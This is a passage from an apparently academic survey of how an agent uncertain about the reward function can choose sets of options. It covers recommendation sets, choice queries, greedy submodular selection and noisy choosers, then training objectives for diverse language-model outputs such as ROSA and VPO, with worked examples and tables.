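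The formula contains no separate probabilities. A taste with probability 0.7 that values an item at 10 contributes 7 to the sum, and so does a taste with probability 0.35 that values it at 20. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that earlier models of this kind therefore can't separate beliefs from tastes. He lets the ranking of menus depend on outside information, such as a forecast. In the published version, *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), this information changes each taste's probability but not its utilities, so changes in the ranking can reveal the probabilities.

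In Kreps's model, different lists of tastes can explain the same ranking of menus. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) make the list essentially unique by letting the person rank menus of lotteries.

An agent with a posterior over reward functions already has the probabilities and the rewards, and can put their products into the formula. It still has to assume that the candidate reward functions use comparable units, as it does when it averages over single options.

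### What a set is worth

Price and Messinger (2005), in *Optimal Recommendation Sets*, apply the same formula to recommender systems, which suggest products to a customer whose preferences they only partly know. They propose showing the set that maximizes the expected value of the customer's own choice from it. The system thus passes its remaining uncertainty back to the one person who can resolve it. For candidate reward functions rᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, the value of a set S is

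V(S) = Σ pᵢ max rᵢ(x), where the maximum is over the options x in S.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, also use this measure and extend it to customers who make mistakes. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, present it alongside a version for agents that limit regret. A set's regret under a candidate is the best attainable reward minus the reward of the best option in the set, and the agent minimizes the largest such regret. Viappiani and Kroer (2013), in *Robust Optimization of Recommendation Sets with the Maximin Utility Criterion*, define the maximin version, which values a set by the reward of its best option under the least favourable candidate.

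In the running example, these measures give:

| Offer | Set value | Worst-case reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1.8 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A and B | 8.8 | 6 | 0 |
| A and C | 7.9 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 3.9 | 3 | 7 |

The three criteria do not all lead to the same single option, but they all lead to offering A and B when the agent may offer two. A and C have the highest average rewards individually, but as a pair they are worth only 7.9, because C is a poor substitute for B when R2 is right.

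Offering both A and B gives a worst-case reward of 6, compared with 3.75 for the maximin mixture, because the person picks from the set after the adversary moves.

The best pair is A and B, because it contains the best option for each candidate. It would still be the best pair if the probabilities, zero points or units changed. When an agent can offer as many options as there are candidates, and the chooser knows which candidate is right, most disagreements between the criteria stop mattering.

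The three criteria disagree again when the set has too few places. Suppose a third candidate, R3, makes a new option D worth 8 and A, B and C worth nothing, while D is worth nothing under R1 and R2. If R1, R2 and R3 have probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, A and B are still the pair with the highest set value, at 8.5. But A and D have the smallest maximum regret, at 6, and C and D are the only pair with a worst case above zero, at 3.

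Whether a set of options is usefully diverse depends on the plausible reward functions. Viappiani and Boutilier contrast this with recommender systems that measure diversity by product features. Two flats can differ in size, price and neighbourhood, but if every plausible tenant prefers the first, offering the second as well adds nothing. Uncertainty about the reward function is therefore a reason to offer different options only when the best option differs between plausible reward functions and someone will choose later with better information. This uncertainty is no reason to randomize, since the agent can choose the options together instead of drawing each one independently.

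### Why the best individual options can make a poor set

Viappiani and Boutilier take an example from Price and Messinger in which a shop has four laptops, rated from 0 to 1 on battery life and speed:

| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Fairly fast | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Fairly long-lasting | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Longest-lasting | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

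Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and the other half are travelling executives who care only about battery life. The two middling laptops have the highest average ratings, but if a shop shows those two, each customer gets a laptop they rate 0.6. If it shows the two extreme laptops instead, each customer gets one they rate 1, so the best pair includes neither of the best single recommendations.

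A compromise helps when one option has to serve everyone, but when people can choose from a set, it takes a place that a specialised option could fill. Suppose a third of the customers are editors, a third are executives, and a third weigh the two features almost equally. The best pair is still the two extreme laptops, although its value falls to 0.841. The fairly long-lasting model belongs in the best set only if the shop can show three laptops, and adding it raises the set's value by just 0.01.

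### Finding a good set

Price and Messinger proved that finding the best set is NP-complete when the reward function comes from a finite list with probabilities. The problem is hard even when each option is worth 1 under some candidate reward functions and 0 under the others. The value of a set is then the total probability of the candidates for which it contains an option worth 1, and maximizing this is a classic covering problem. If the size of the set is fixed, the agent can check every set, but the number of sets grows quickly with the size. With 506 houses, there are about 128,000 pairs and about 270 billion sets of five.

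A simple shortcut is greedy selection, which starts with the best single option and keeps adding whichever option raises the set value most. It works well because set value is submodular, meaning an option never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. In the running example, B adds 1.8 to {A} but 0.9 to {A, C}.

This holds in general because, under any single reward function, a new option adds only the amount, if any, by which it beats the best option already in the set. Adding other options first can't make that best option worse, so the new option then adds no more than it would have before. Averaging over the candidate reward functions preserves this inequality.

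Submodularity limits how far greedy selection can fall short. Suppose the best set of k options has value V*, and the agent has so far built a set with value V. Adding all k options of the best set would raise the value by at least V* − V. Because of submodularity, the gains from adding each of them alone sum to at least this much, so one of them must add at least (V* − V)/k. The greedy choice adds no less, and each step therefore removes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. If rewards are never negative and the empty set counts as zero, k steps reach at least

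1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of the optimum. This is 75 per cent for pairs and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, for large sets. Viappiani and Boutilier take the result from Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher.

In the running example, greedy selection picks A and then B, which is optimal. With the two types of laptop customer, it picks a middling model first and then an extreme one, which gives a value of 0.8 when the best possible is 1.

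The percentage offers limited reassurance because it depends on which value counts as zero. If every laptop were worth 10 more, 75 per cent of the optimum would be 8.25, and any single laptop would exceed that. Measuring the improvement over the best single option is more informative. By the same argument, a greedy pair achieves at least half of the largest improvement possible with any pair. In the laptop example, it gains 0.25 out of a possible 0.45.

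The argument doesn't apply to the worst-case versions. In the running example, a greedy maximin agent starts with C, which guarantees 3. Adding A or B alone leaves the guarantee at 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer either and can't reach the pair that guarantees 6.

Choosing options greedily to limit regret can also fail. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with five options, each scored on two features: F (0.35, 0.68), G (0.9, 0.2), H (0, 0.75), J (1, 0) and K (0.5, 0.3). The reward is a weighted average of the two scores, and the weight can be anything from 0 to 1. K is the best single choice, with a largest regret of 0.5, but every pair that includes K has a largest regret of at least 0.45. F and J have largest regrets of 0.65 and 0.75 on their own, but 0.07 as a pair.

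### The best set is also the best question

An agent can use a set of options as a question. It shows the set, someone names their favourite, and the agent updates its probabilities before picking one option from everything available. The value of the question is the average reward of that final option:

Q(S) = Σ P(x named) × max E[r(y) | x named], where the sum is over x in S and the maximum is over all available options y.

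The set value can be written in the same way, except that the person simply receives the option they named:

V(S) = Σ P(x named) × E[r(x) | x named].

*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that, for a given number of options, the set with the highest set value is also the best question, provided people answer correctly. The two aims therefore don't conflict, although one might expect the most informative question to include options that nobody should end up with. The proof constructs a new set, T(S), by replacing each option in S with the best final option given that the person names the original.

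1. Q(S) is at least V(S), because the agent can always hand over the option that the person named.
2. V(T(S)) is at least Q(S). Whatever the true reward function, the final option the person would have received after answering is in T(S). Someone choosing from T(S) can take that option or a better one.
3. Let S* be the set with the highest set value among sets of k options. For any other set S of that size, Q(S*) ≥ V(S*) ≥ V(T(S)) ≥ Q(S), so no question of that size beats S*.

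If two answers lead to the same final option, T(S) has fewer than k members. The agent can then add any other options without lowering the set's value.

In the running example, asking someone to choose between A and C is as informative as asking about A and B, but A and C are a worse set to offer. Someone with R1 names A and someone with R2 names C, so the answer reveals which function is right. The agent then takes A or B accordingly, and either question is worth 8.8. As an offer, though, A and C are worth only 7.9. If each option is replaced with the best one given that someone names it, A stays and C becomes B, which produces the best set in one step.

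The same proof, with the inequalities reversed, works for agents that limit regret, and Viappiani and Kroer prove the corresponding result for maximin. In the five-option example, asking about F and G reduces the largest regret to 0.07 whatever the answer, and so does asking about F and J. But someone who must keep F or G can lose 0.1.

An agent that builds sets this way doesn't need separate phases for learning and recommending. A shopper can stop and take one of the options on the screen, or keep choosing and get better suggestions. The agent also never needs to ask about imaginary products, since the best question contains only available ones. However, the result covers only one question at a time. A question that reveals little by itself may make the next one very informative, but the best sequence of questions is usually too hard to compute.

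### How well this works in simulations

Viappiani and Boutilier tested these methods on simulated customers, mainly with a database of 187 student flats. A program repeatedly showed a simulated tenant a few flats, recorded which one the tenant preferred, and updated its estimate of what the tenant wanted.

In the regret version, the largest possible regret of the recommendation reached zero after about 35 questions on average with three flats per question, and after about 20 with five. The program was already recommending the best flat after about 25 and 10 questions respectively, but it needed the rest to prove this. Showing the three flats with the smallest individual regrets took about 50 questions to reach zero, and for the first 35 it reduced the largest regret no faster than showing three flats at random.

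In the Bayesian version, with two flats per question, the program found the best flat after about 10 to 15 questions. Greedy selection did almost as well as exact optimization and was much faster. The 2011 paper reports these times, where query iteration means applying T repeatedly until the set stops improving:

| Database | Best question, exact | Best set, exact | Greedy set | Query iteration |
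|---|---|---|---|---|
| 187 flats | 1,815 s | 405 s | 1.02 s | 0.15 s |
| 506 houses | 2 weeks | 2 days | 0.93 s | 0.05 s |

The first two columns show a practical benefit of the equivalence. An agent that only wants a good question can look for the best set instead, so it doesn't have to work out its final choice after every possible answer. Query iteration is even faster, but it can stop at a set that isn't the best, and its results depend on where it starts.

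Viappiani and Kroer measured the worst-case reward of sets of different sizes on randomly generated products with ten yes-or-no features. The worst-case reward was 0.218 for the best single product, 0.375 for the best pair, 0.389 for three products and 0.391 for four. Adding the second product accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement from one product to four. The pattern was almost the same in problems with five features, which suggests that a cautious agent may get most of the benefit of a set by offering just two options.

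These experiments test algorithms and provide little evidence about people. Viappiani and Boutilier computed each average from 20 to 100 simulated runs. The simulated customers had exactly the type of reward function that the program assumed, and in the Bayesian tests the program also started from the correct prior. Real shoppers could have preferences that no weighting of the listed features describes.

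### When the chooser makes mistakes

All the advantages of offering a set depend on whoever chooses from it. Suppose the chooser picks the wrong option from A and B with probability ε, whichever reward function is right. The pair is then worth

0.7 × 10(1 − ε) + 0.3 × 6(1 − ε) = 8.8(1 − ε),

which beats taking A alone only if ε is below about 0.20. At an error rate of 0.3, offering the pair is worth about 6.2, so the agent would do better to take A without consulting anyone. A and C are no better a choice for an unreliable chooser, since that pair beats A alone only if ε is below about 0.16.

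An agent can protect itself from the chooser's errors by treating the pick as evidence and making the final decision itself. If the chooser picks B, the agent gives R2 more probability, but once ε exceeds the same threshold of 0.20, R1 is still probable enough that the agent takes A anyway. With this policy, the average reward never falls below 7. Asking is therefore safer than delegating when the agent has a realistic estimate of the error rate.

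More cautious agents can tolerate a less reliable chooser. If the chooser errs at rate ε, offering A and B gives a worst-case expected reward of 6(1 − ε), which is higher than the 3.75 guaranteed by the maximin mixture when ε is below 0.375. The largest expected regret is 10ε, which is lower than the regret-limiting mixture's 3.75 over the same range. The averaging agent has less to gain from the chooser because taking A already does well on average.

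A larger set can also be worse when the chooser makes mistakes. Viappiani and Boutilier study a model in which the chooser picks each inferior option with the same small probability. If that probability is 0.1, the set of A and B is worth 7.92, but adding C lowers the value to 7.34, because C is never the best option and can be picked by mistake. In this model, the best set of at most k options is still the best question of at most k options. Set value is still submodular, but because adding options can lower it, the guarantee for a randomized form of greedy selection drops to about 37 per cent of the optimum.

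In a more realistic model, people rarely make serious mistakes and often make trivial ones. The chooser picks each option with probability proportional to e^(β × reward), as the expert does in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. When two options differ in reward by z, the expected loss from mistakes is z / (1 + e^(βz)). This loss is small when z is small, because either choice gives nearly the same reward, and when z is large, because mistakes are rare. It peaks at about 0.28/β, when z is about 1.28/β and the chooser errs 22 per cent of the time. For sets of three options, the maximum is about 0.46/β.

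The equivalence between sets and questions therefore still holds approximately. The best set is now only a near-optimal question, but its value as an offer is within the same bound of the best question's value. The best set and the best question can differ under heavy noise. With β = 1 and every weight equally likely in the five-option example, the best pair to offer is F and G, worth 0.555, while the best question is H or J, worth 0.570. This is probably because F and G are both tolerable if chosen by mistake, whereas H and J are opposites, so even an unreliable choice between them is informative. Both gains are small, since the best single option is worth 0.55.

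Viappiani and Boutilier stress how small the bound is, and their data support this for fairly careful choosers. Among all pairs of flats, the average loss from mistakes was 0.0087 with β = 10, against a bound of 0.028. The noise also delayed the search only a little, as greedy selection with three flats per question found the best flat after five questions when β was 20 and after about twelve when β was 5. But on the 506 houses with β = 5, it settled on an inferior house in a few runs.

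The bound guarantees less when β is low. If β = 0.1 in the running example, it allows a loss of 2.8, while a perfect chooser would add only 1.8 to the value of taking A. The pair is actually worth 6.3 when the chooser has β = 0.1, so offering it is worse than taking A.

Wrong answers cause a different problem for agents that use an uncertainty set. These agents discard every reward function that contradicts an answer, so a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the true function. Viappiani and Boutilier call this the main limitation of the regret approach. They also mention a further difficulty with maximin. Often no single question can improve the worst case, so the agent has little basis for choosing what to ask.

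### Who is able to choose?

The argument for offering a set is strongest when the candidate reward functions represent different users, because each user can pick the right option for them from A and B. When only one reward function is right and nobody knows which, the argument is weakest, because it then depends on the chance that someone might learn more before choosing.

Kreps's first condition, that a larger menu is never worse, also assumes that the person choosing the menu agrees with the person who later chooses from it. Dekel and colleagues relax this and let an agent sometimes prefer a smaller menu, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without a dessert menu. In the running example, suppose someone with R1 is tempted by B and picks it with probability t, while someone with R2 always chooses correctly. The pair is then worth 8.8 − 7t, so the agent should withhold B once t exceeds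 about 0.26.

The agent may still be unable to predict such behaviour. In *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, Ahn and Sarver study a person who first ranks menus and then chooses from them, and identify when the person's rankings reflect correct predictions of their own later choices. An agent that offers sets to other people needs similar evidence that it predicts their choices correctly. It can record what people choose from the sets, but to check whether R1 users choose A and R2 users choose B, it also needs some other way to tell which users are which.

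## The case for training a policy whose samples cover the candidates

A language model can't list its possible answers and compare every pair, as a shop can with its laptops. It usually produces a set by sampling the same policy several times, so its designers need a policy whose independent samples make a good set together. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a training objective for this purpose, called Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). They present diversity as a rational response to uncertainty about the reward function. A policy trained under that uncertainty should spread its samples without a separate reward for variety.

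### The best of several draws

ROSA samples a reward function R from the posterior and n actions Y₁, …, Yₙ independently from the policy. It then counts only the best action:

maximize E[ max( R(Y₁), …, R(Yₙ) ) ]

The expectation is over both the reward function R and the draws, and the same R scores all n draws. The objective is therefore the set value of n actions, averaged over the sets the policy produces.

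In the running example, suppose the policy takes A with probability p and B otherwise. Two draws include A with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and B with probability 1 − p², so the policy scores

7 × [1 − (1 − p)²] + 1.8 × [1 − p²].

This is highest at p = 0.795, where it equals 7.37. Always taking A scores 7, and giving C any probability lowers the score.

The optimum is random only because the objective combines an uncertain reward function with a set. With one draw, or with the average of the draws in place of the maximum, ROSA reduces to the expected-reward criterion, so a deterministic policy is optimal. With several draws but only one possible reward function, repeating the best action already gives the highest possible maximum, so a deterministic policy is optimal again. (Koyamada and colleagues had already noticed that combining the two makes the optimum random, in work on exploration.)

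Applying a nonlinear function to each action's rewards can't replace scoring a set of actions together. Suppose all candidates are equally likely and each rewards a different single answer. By symmetry, the function gives every rewarded answer the same score, so always giving the same rewarded answer is optimal. A function of the policy's expected reward under each candidate can favour a mixture, as maximin does, but GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the usual way of estimating the gradient of such a function from samples is biased.

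Like set value, the maximum assumes that someone who knows the right reward function will pick the best option. If only one draw will be used, ROSA gives no reason to randomize. The claim that uncertainty makes diversity rational is therefore too broad.

### How the training works

ROSA uses a policy gradient, as PG-BROIL does. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the credit that each draw receives in three steps:

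1. Treat the n draws as one large action whose reward is the maximum. Because the draws are independent, the log-probability of the large action is the sum of log π(Yᵢ) over the draws.
2. The gradient of the objective is then the expected value of the maximum times Σ ∇ log π(Yᵢ), where ∇ log π(Yᵢ) is the direction that makes Yᵢ more likely.
3. From the maximum in the i-th term, subtract the maximum over the other draws. This amount doesn't depend on Yᵢ, and ∇ log π(Yᵢ) averages zero, so the subtraction reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

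The result is

gradient = E[ Σᵢ ( maxⱼ R(Yⱼ) − max_{j≠i} R(Yⱼ) ) ∇ log π(Yᵢ) ].

Each draw gets credit for how much it raises the set's best reward. If the three draws are A, A and B, neither A gets any credit, because the other A gives the same reward. B gets 6 under R2 and nothing under R1, for an average of 1.8. A policy that nearly always takes A will therefore learn to take B more often.

This credit becomes scarce as the policy improves, because most sets then contain two good draws and neither adds anything. A large n makes the credit even scarcer. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that, for m equally likely candidates, the objective is most sharply curved around its optimum when n is about 2m. They suggest using between 2 and 2m draws. They also test a soft maximum, which weights each draw's reward by e^reward and so leaves some credit for repeated successes.

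### How often the policy should give each answer

The theorems cover a single decision in which each of m candidates gives a reward of 1 to one answer, different for each candidate, and 0 to everything else. Such rewards are called one-hot. If candidate i has probability αᵢ and the policy gives its answer with probability pᵢ, all n draws miss that answer with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The policy's score is

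Σ αᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

The score increases with pᵢ at a rate of n αᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls as pᵢ rises. At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every answer in use, since otherwise shifting probability from one answer to another would raise the score. If the candidates are equally likely, the only optimum for n ≥ 2 is therefore to give each answer with probability 1/m.

If the candidates aren't equally likely, equal rates require 1 − pᵢ to be proportional to αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)). When k answers are in use, their probabilities sum to 1, so the k values of 1 − pᵢ sum to k − 1. This gives the formula

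pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1)),

where the sum runs over the k most probable candidates, and k is the largest number for which every one of these probabilities is positive.

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the optimal shares are 0.70 and 0.30 for two draws and 0.60 and 0.40 for three, and both approach 0.50 as the number of draws grows. With many draws, the more likely answer is almost certain to appear anyway, so raising the other answer's share helps more.

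GX-Chen and colleagues describe the resulting diversity as calibrated to the uncertainty, but the optimal policy generally doesn't sample answers in proportion to the candidates' probabilities. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the optimal policy for two or three draws never gives the third answer. For four draws, it gives the three answers with probabilities of about 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11. Whether an unlikely candidate gets any coverage therefore depends on the number of draws, n, as well as on the evidence.

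GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for equally likely one-hot candidates, the equal split is optimal under other set scores as well as the maximum. It is also optimal under any score that increases with every successful draw, but by less each time, such as the soft maximum. The draws spread across the candidates because a second success under the same reward function adds less to the score than the first.

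### What the spread costs

According to GX-Chen and colleagues, ROSA achieves diversity without sacrificing expected reward. This is true for equally likely one-hot candidates, because every rewarded answer, and therefore any mixture of them, has the same average reward. When the weights are unequal, diversity lowers expected reward. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and n = 2, a single draw from the optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 0.70 for always giving the likelier answer.

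The running example shows how the cost grows:

| Draws the policy is optimized for | Probability of A | Average value of the set | Average reward of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.795 | 7.37 | 5.94 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 8.01 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 8.59 | 4.84 |

The lower reward of each draw is acceptable if someone will see all the draws and choose well. But designers must choose n before training, and users may later take a different number of samples. Two draws from the policy optimized for five are worth 6.98 on average, slightly less than always taking A.

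The assumption of one-hot rewards leaves out compromises such as C. If C were worth 4 under both candidates instead of 3, the best policy for two draws would take it about 5 per cent of the time. The best pair would still be A and B, but an agent that draws independently can't guarantee one of each, and C gives it some protection against drawing the same option twice.

ROSA also depends on the scale of each candidate's rewards, as any average over candidates does. Multiplying the rewards under R2 by 4 lowers the best probability of A for two draws from 0.795 to 0.49.

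### Entropy and diversity bonuses

The most common way to keep a policy varied is to add an entropy bonus to its reward. Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. GX-Chen and colleagues compare this bonus and several others with ROSA, using three actions, X, Y and Z. One reward function gives 1 to X only, another gives 1 to Y only, and the two are equally likely. The other methods use the sum of the two functions, which gives 1 to X, 1 to Y and 0 to Z.

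With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy picks each action with probability proportional to e^(reward/c), where c is the bonus's coefficient. When c = 1, it takes X and Y 42 per cent of the time each and the worthless Z 16 per cent. When c = 0.1, it almost never takes Z, but it becomes very sensitive to small differences between good actions. If Y earned 0.8 instead of 1, the policy at this setting would take X about seven times as often as Y.

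The bonus can also reverse the order of less-than-optimal policies. With c = 1, choosing evenly among all three actions scores 1.77, while always choosing X scores 1. (Some researchers defend entropy for a different reason, as protection against an adversarial reward function.)

Diversity bonuses favor actions that differ from the other draws. One version multiplies each action's reward by its average distance from the other draws, where the distance is 1 between different actions and 0 between identical ones. This version correctly ranks an even split between X and Y as the best policy. But it gives an even split between X and Z a score of 0.25 and always taking X a score of 0, even though always taking X earns twice the reward of that split.

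Another version multiplies the average reward of the set by the average distance between its members. With four draws, the best policy that treats X and Y alike takes Z about 9 per cent of the time, because Z makes the set more diverse even though it is worthless.

GX-Chen and colleagues criticize additive bonuses for being extremely sensitive to scale. In this example, though, adding α times the average distance works well. For any α above 0 and up to 1, the optimal policy splits evenly between X and Y and never takes Z. Above 1, it starts to take Z. But this threshold depends on the units of the reward, which the designer may not know in practice.

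Under ROSA, shifting probability from Z to X or Y always raises the score, which isn't true of the multiplicative bonuses. GX-Chen and colleagues also claim that ROSA orders suboptimal policies correctly by their rewards, but this is false if they mean average reward. With four draws, a policy that takes X 45 per cent of the time, Y 45 per cent and Z 10 per cent scores 0.91, while always taking X scores 0.5 despite its higher average reward. Like the multiplicative bonuses, ROSA trades average reward for coverage, but it has the advantage of giving credit only for covering actions that at least one candidate reward function rewards.

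A drawback of ROSA is that it needs more information than an entropy bonus or a diversity bonus. An entropy bonus requires only a reward function, and a diversity bonus also requires a measure of difference between actions. ROSA requires a distribution over reward functions, and the diversity it produces is useful only to the extent that this distribution is accurate.

### Three experiments

The first experiment gives a small transformer two opposite reward functions. The model reads three integers and writes five. Under R₁, it earns +1 if all five have the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer it read, −1 if all five have the opposite parity, and 0 if they are mixed. R₂ is the negative of R₁, so the two rewards average to zero for every output.

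The model learned nothing from ordinary training or from training with a multiplicative diversity bonus. The model trained with ROSA satisfied a given reward function about half the time with one sample, and it produced both kinds of answer over more samples.

The average reward of a single draw did not and could not improve. The better of two draws from a policy that splits evenly between the two parities has an expected reward of 0.5 under either reward function, compared with 0 for a policy that always mixes parities. The experiment shows that ROSA can learn to offer alternatives when the mean reward function contains no information.

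For the second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mathematics problems using four equally weighted reward functions. Each gives 1 for a correct answer in a different length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. The mean reward is the same for all correct answers within these ranges, so maximizing it doesn't favor any length.

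Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four length ranges. Overall pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, was about the same for both.

This is good evidence that ROSA can add a specified kind of variety without making answers less accurate, but that variety isn't necessarily useful. In one published example, the model's short answer to a problem about complex numbers is 196 characters and its long answer is 4,245. The long answer repeats the two-step calculation several times and lists general uses of complex numbers. The reward depended only on correctness and length, so the padded answer earned full reward.

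The third experiment more closely resembles uncertainty about a single true reward function. The policy observes a number x between 0 and 10 and chooses a number y between 0 and 4. There are six candidate reward functions, with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Each has a curve that gives the best y for each x, and the reward falls quickly as y moves away from the curve. The curves meet at some values of x and are far apart at others.

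Ordinary training with a small entropy bonus settled on the candidates with the most weight. A large bonus made the policy cover more candidates, but it also took many actions that no candidate favours. ROSA covered all the best choices and took few other actions. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this coverage as proportional to the weights. With the eight draws they used, their formula predicts shares of about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.12 for candidates with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 where the curves are far apart. These shares are close to proportional, but more draws would make them more even.

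All three experiments specify the distribution over reward functions in advance, so they test the training method but not how to obtain such a distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a model with a panel of judges, some of which were wrong, and this raises the separate problem of unreliable candidates.

### Draws that take account of each other

Independent draws lose value because the policy can't prevent them from repeating an option. In the running example, two draws from the best policy are the same option 67 per cent of the time, so they are worth less than the 8.8 that A and B are worth when chosen together. It takes about seven independent draws to come within 1 per cent of that value.

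The draws can stay random without being independent. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) builds on arithmetic sampling, which represents the policy's probabilities as arcs of a circle. Arithmetic sampling picks one random point and spaces the others evenly around the circle from it, whereas ordinary sampling picks a separate random point for each answer. Each point is still equally likely to land anywhere on the circle, so the distribution of each answer stays the same.

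Suppose a policy takes A or B with equal probability. A pair of independent draws is worth 6.6 on average. If the policy stays the same but the two draws use points half a turn apart, they always give different options, so the pair is worth 8.8.

The words and parts of words on a language model's circle are usually in an arbitrary order, so two evenly spaced points might land on "Christmas" and "christmas". Sato reorders the vocabulary to put similar words next to each other, which makes evenly spaced points more likely to differ in meaning.

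He tested this on ProtoQA, a set of survey questions with many valid answers, by drawing three answers per question from four small models. Arithmetic sampling, with or without his new order, covered 2 to 4 percentage points more of the human answers than independent sampling. The new order accounted for at most 0.33 points of this, so nearly all the gain came from spacing the draws.

Another approach is to draw many candidates and then choose a set from them. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) does this with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of good but dissimilar items. It represents each answer's meaning as a direction in space. For two answers with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, which is the cosine of the angle between their directions, the probability of choosing the pair is proportional to

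q₁ q₂ (1 − s²).

Two answers with the same meaning have s = 1 and are never chosen together. On a set of school mathematics problems, this method made the answers more diverse, but pass@k stayed within 0.01 of its previous value. Viappiani and Boutilier's objection to feature-based diversity may explain why. The method measures quality by the model's own probability for an answer and similarity by meaning, so it can choose answers that differ in ways that don't affect whether any of them is right. The measure of meaning also separated correct from incorrect reasoning only weakly.

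### Training a model to write the whole set

A language model can also write several answers in sequence, conditioning each on the earlier ones. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train models to do this. The model reasons once and then gives K distinct answers, and its reward is the number of them that are valid. If only one answer is valid, the model is rewarded only when that answer is among the K.

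They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give three answers and compared its answers with three independent samples from a model trained to give one answer. Each cell in the table lists the single-answer model's result first.

| Test | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnoses | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 1,191 → 677 |
| Questions with missing evidence | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 1,466 → 544 |
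| Programming | 0.98 → 1.35 | 0.29 → 0.49 | 512 → 235 |

For the model that writes sets, the middle column gives the accuracy of its first answer. This model uses fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because it reasons once instead of three times. On diagnosis, its sets contain more correct answers, but its first answer is less often correct. This training is therefore better suited to a doctor who will consider several diagnoses than to a system that will act on the first.

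The diversity figures for programming are less convincing, because two programs count as different if their syntax differs. In the paper's own example, which checks whether two numbers have the same number of digits, the first and third programs both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths. The only difference is that the third stores the text in variables first.

A second version of the training also has the model give a probability that each answer is correct, and penalizes inaccurate probabilities. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis 0.4 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each. These probabilities could help someone choose from the set. They were accurate overall for diagnosis, but for questions with missing evidence they tended to add up to 1, even though fewer than 30 per cent of the model's sets contained the right answer.

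Counting valid answers gives the model no reason to provide answers that are good in different ways. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, add that incentive. Their method, VPO, applies to tasks in which the reward has several components, such as the separate tests that a program must pass. The model writes a set S, and every answer y in it receives a list of scores r(y), one for each component. The set's reward is

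R(S) = E[ max over y in S of Σ wᵢ rᵢ(y) ],

where the weights wᵢ are non-negative, sum to 1 and are drawn uniformly from all such combinations. In training, they drew 100 sets of weights for each prompt, found the best of three answers under each set, and averaged the results.

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is ROSA's objective with each choice of weights as a candidate reward function. Unlike ROSA's, VPO's answers aren't independent, so the model can learn to write A first and B second, and can in principle reach the 8.8 that independent draws can't.

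Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best sets are diverse. They call an answer supported if it is the only best answer under some choice of weights. By continuity, it is also the only best answer under all sufficiently similar weights, which together have positive probability, so adding a missing supported answer to a set always raises R. The best set contains every supported answer if it has room for them all, and otherwise contains no duplicates.

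Some good compromises are never supported. If two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1), a third that scores (0.49, 0.49) loses to one of them under any weights, even though neither matches or beats it on both components. Someone who needs a little of both would want the third answer, but VPO gives the policy no incentive to produce it.

### Does training for coverage help?

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested VPO on four tasks. In the maze task, a model plans a route to the exit and can collect gold or diamonds on the way, but it never has enough steps to reach both corners where they lie. The other three tasks involve answering questions that require several documents, following chains of clues about unnamed entities, and calling software tools. For each problem, they took 30 answers and recorded the highest score under the fixed weighting of components that ordinary training had used as its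 reward.

| Task | Untrained model | Ordinary training | Best-of-k training | Sets with a fixed reward | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.436 | 0.593 |
| Several documents | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.633 | 0.832 |
| Chains of clues | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.279 |
| Tool calls | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.952 |

Best-of-k training optimizes the best of several independent answers under a single reward function. The next column is for the method of Puri and colleagues. Among the trained models, VPO did best on three tasks and almost tied for best on tool calls. With three answers instead of 30, best-of-k training beat VPO on every task except the chains of clues.

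On the maze task, the untrained model beat every trained model, including VPO, when allowed 30 attempts. With three attempts, VPO was better, at 0.512 against 0.341. Training evidently improved the typical answer here but removed some good routes that many attempts would otherwise have found.

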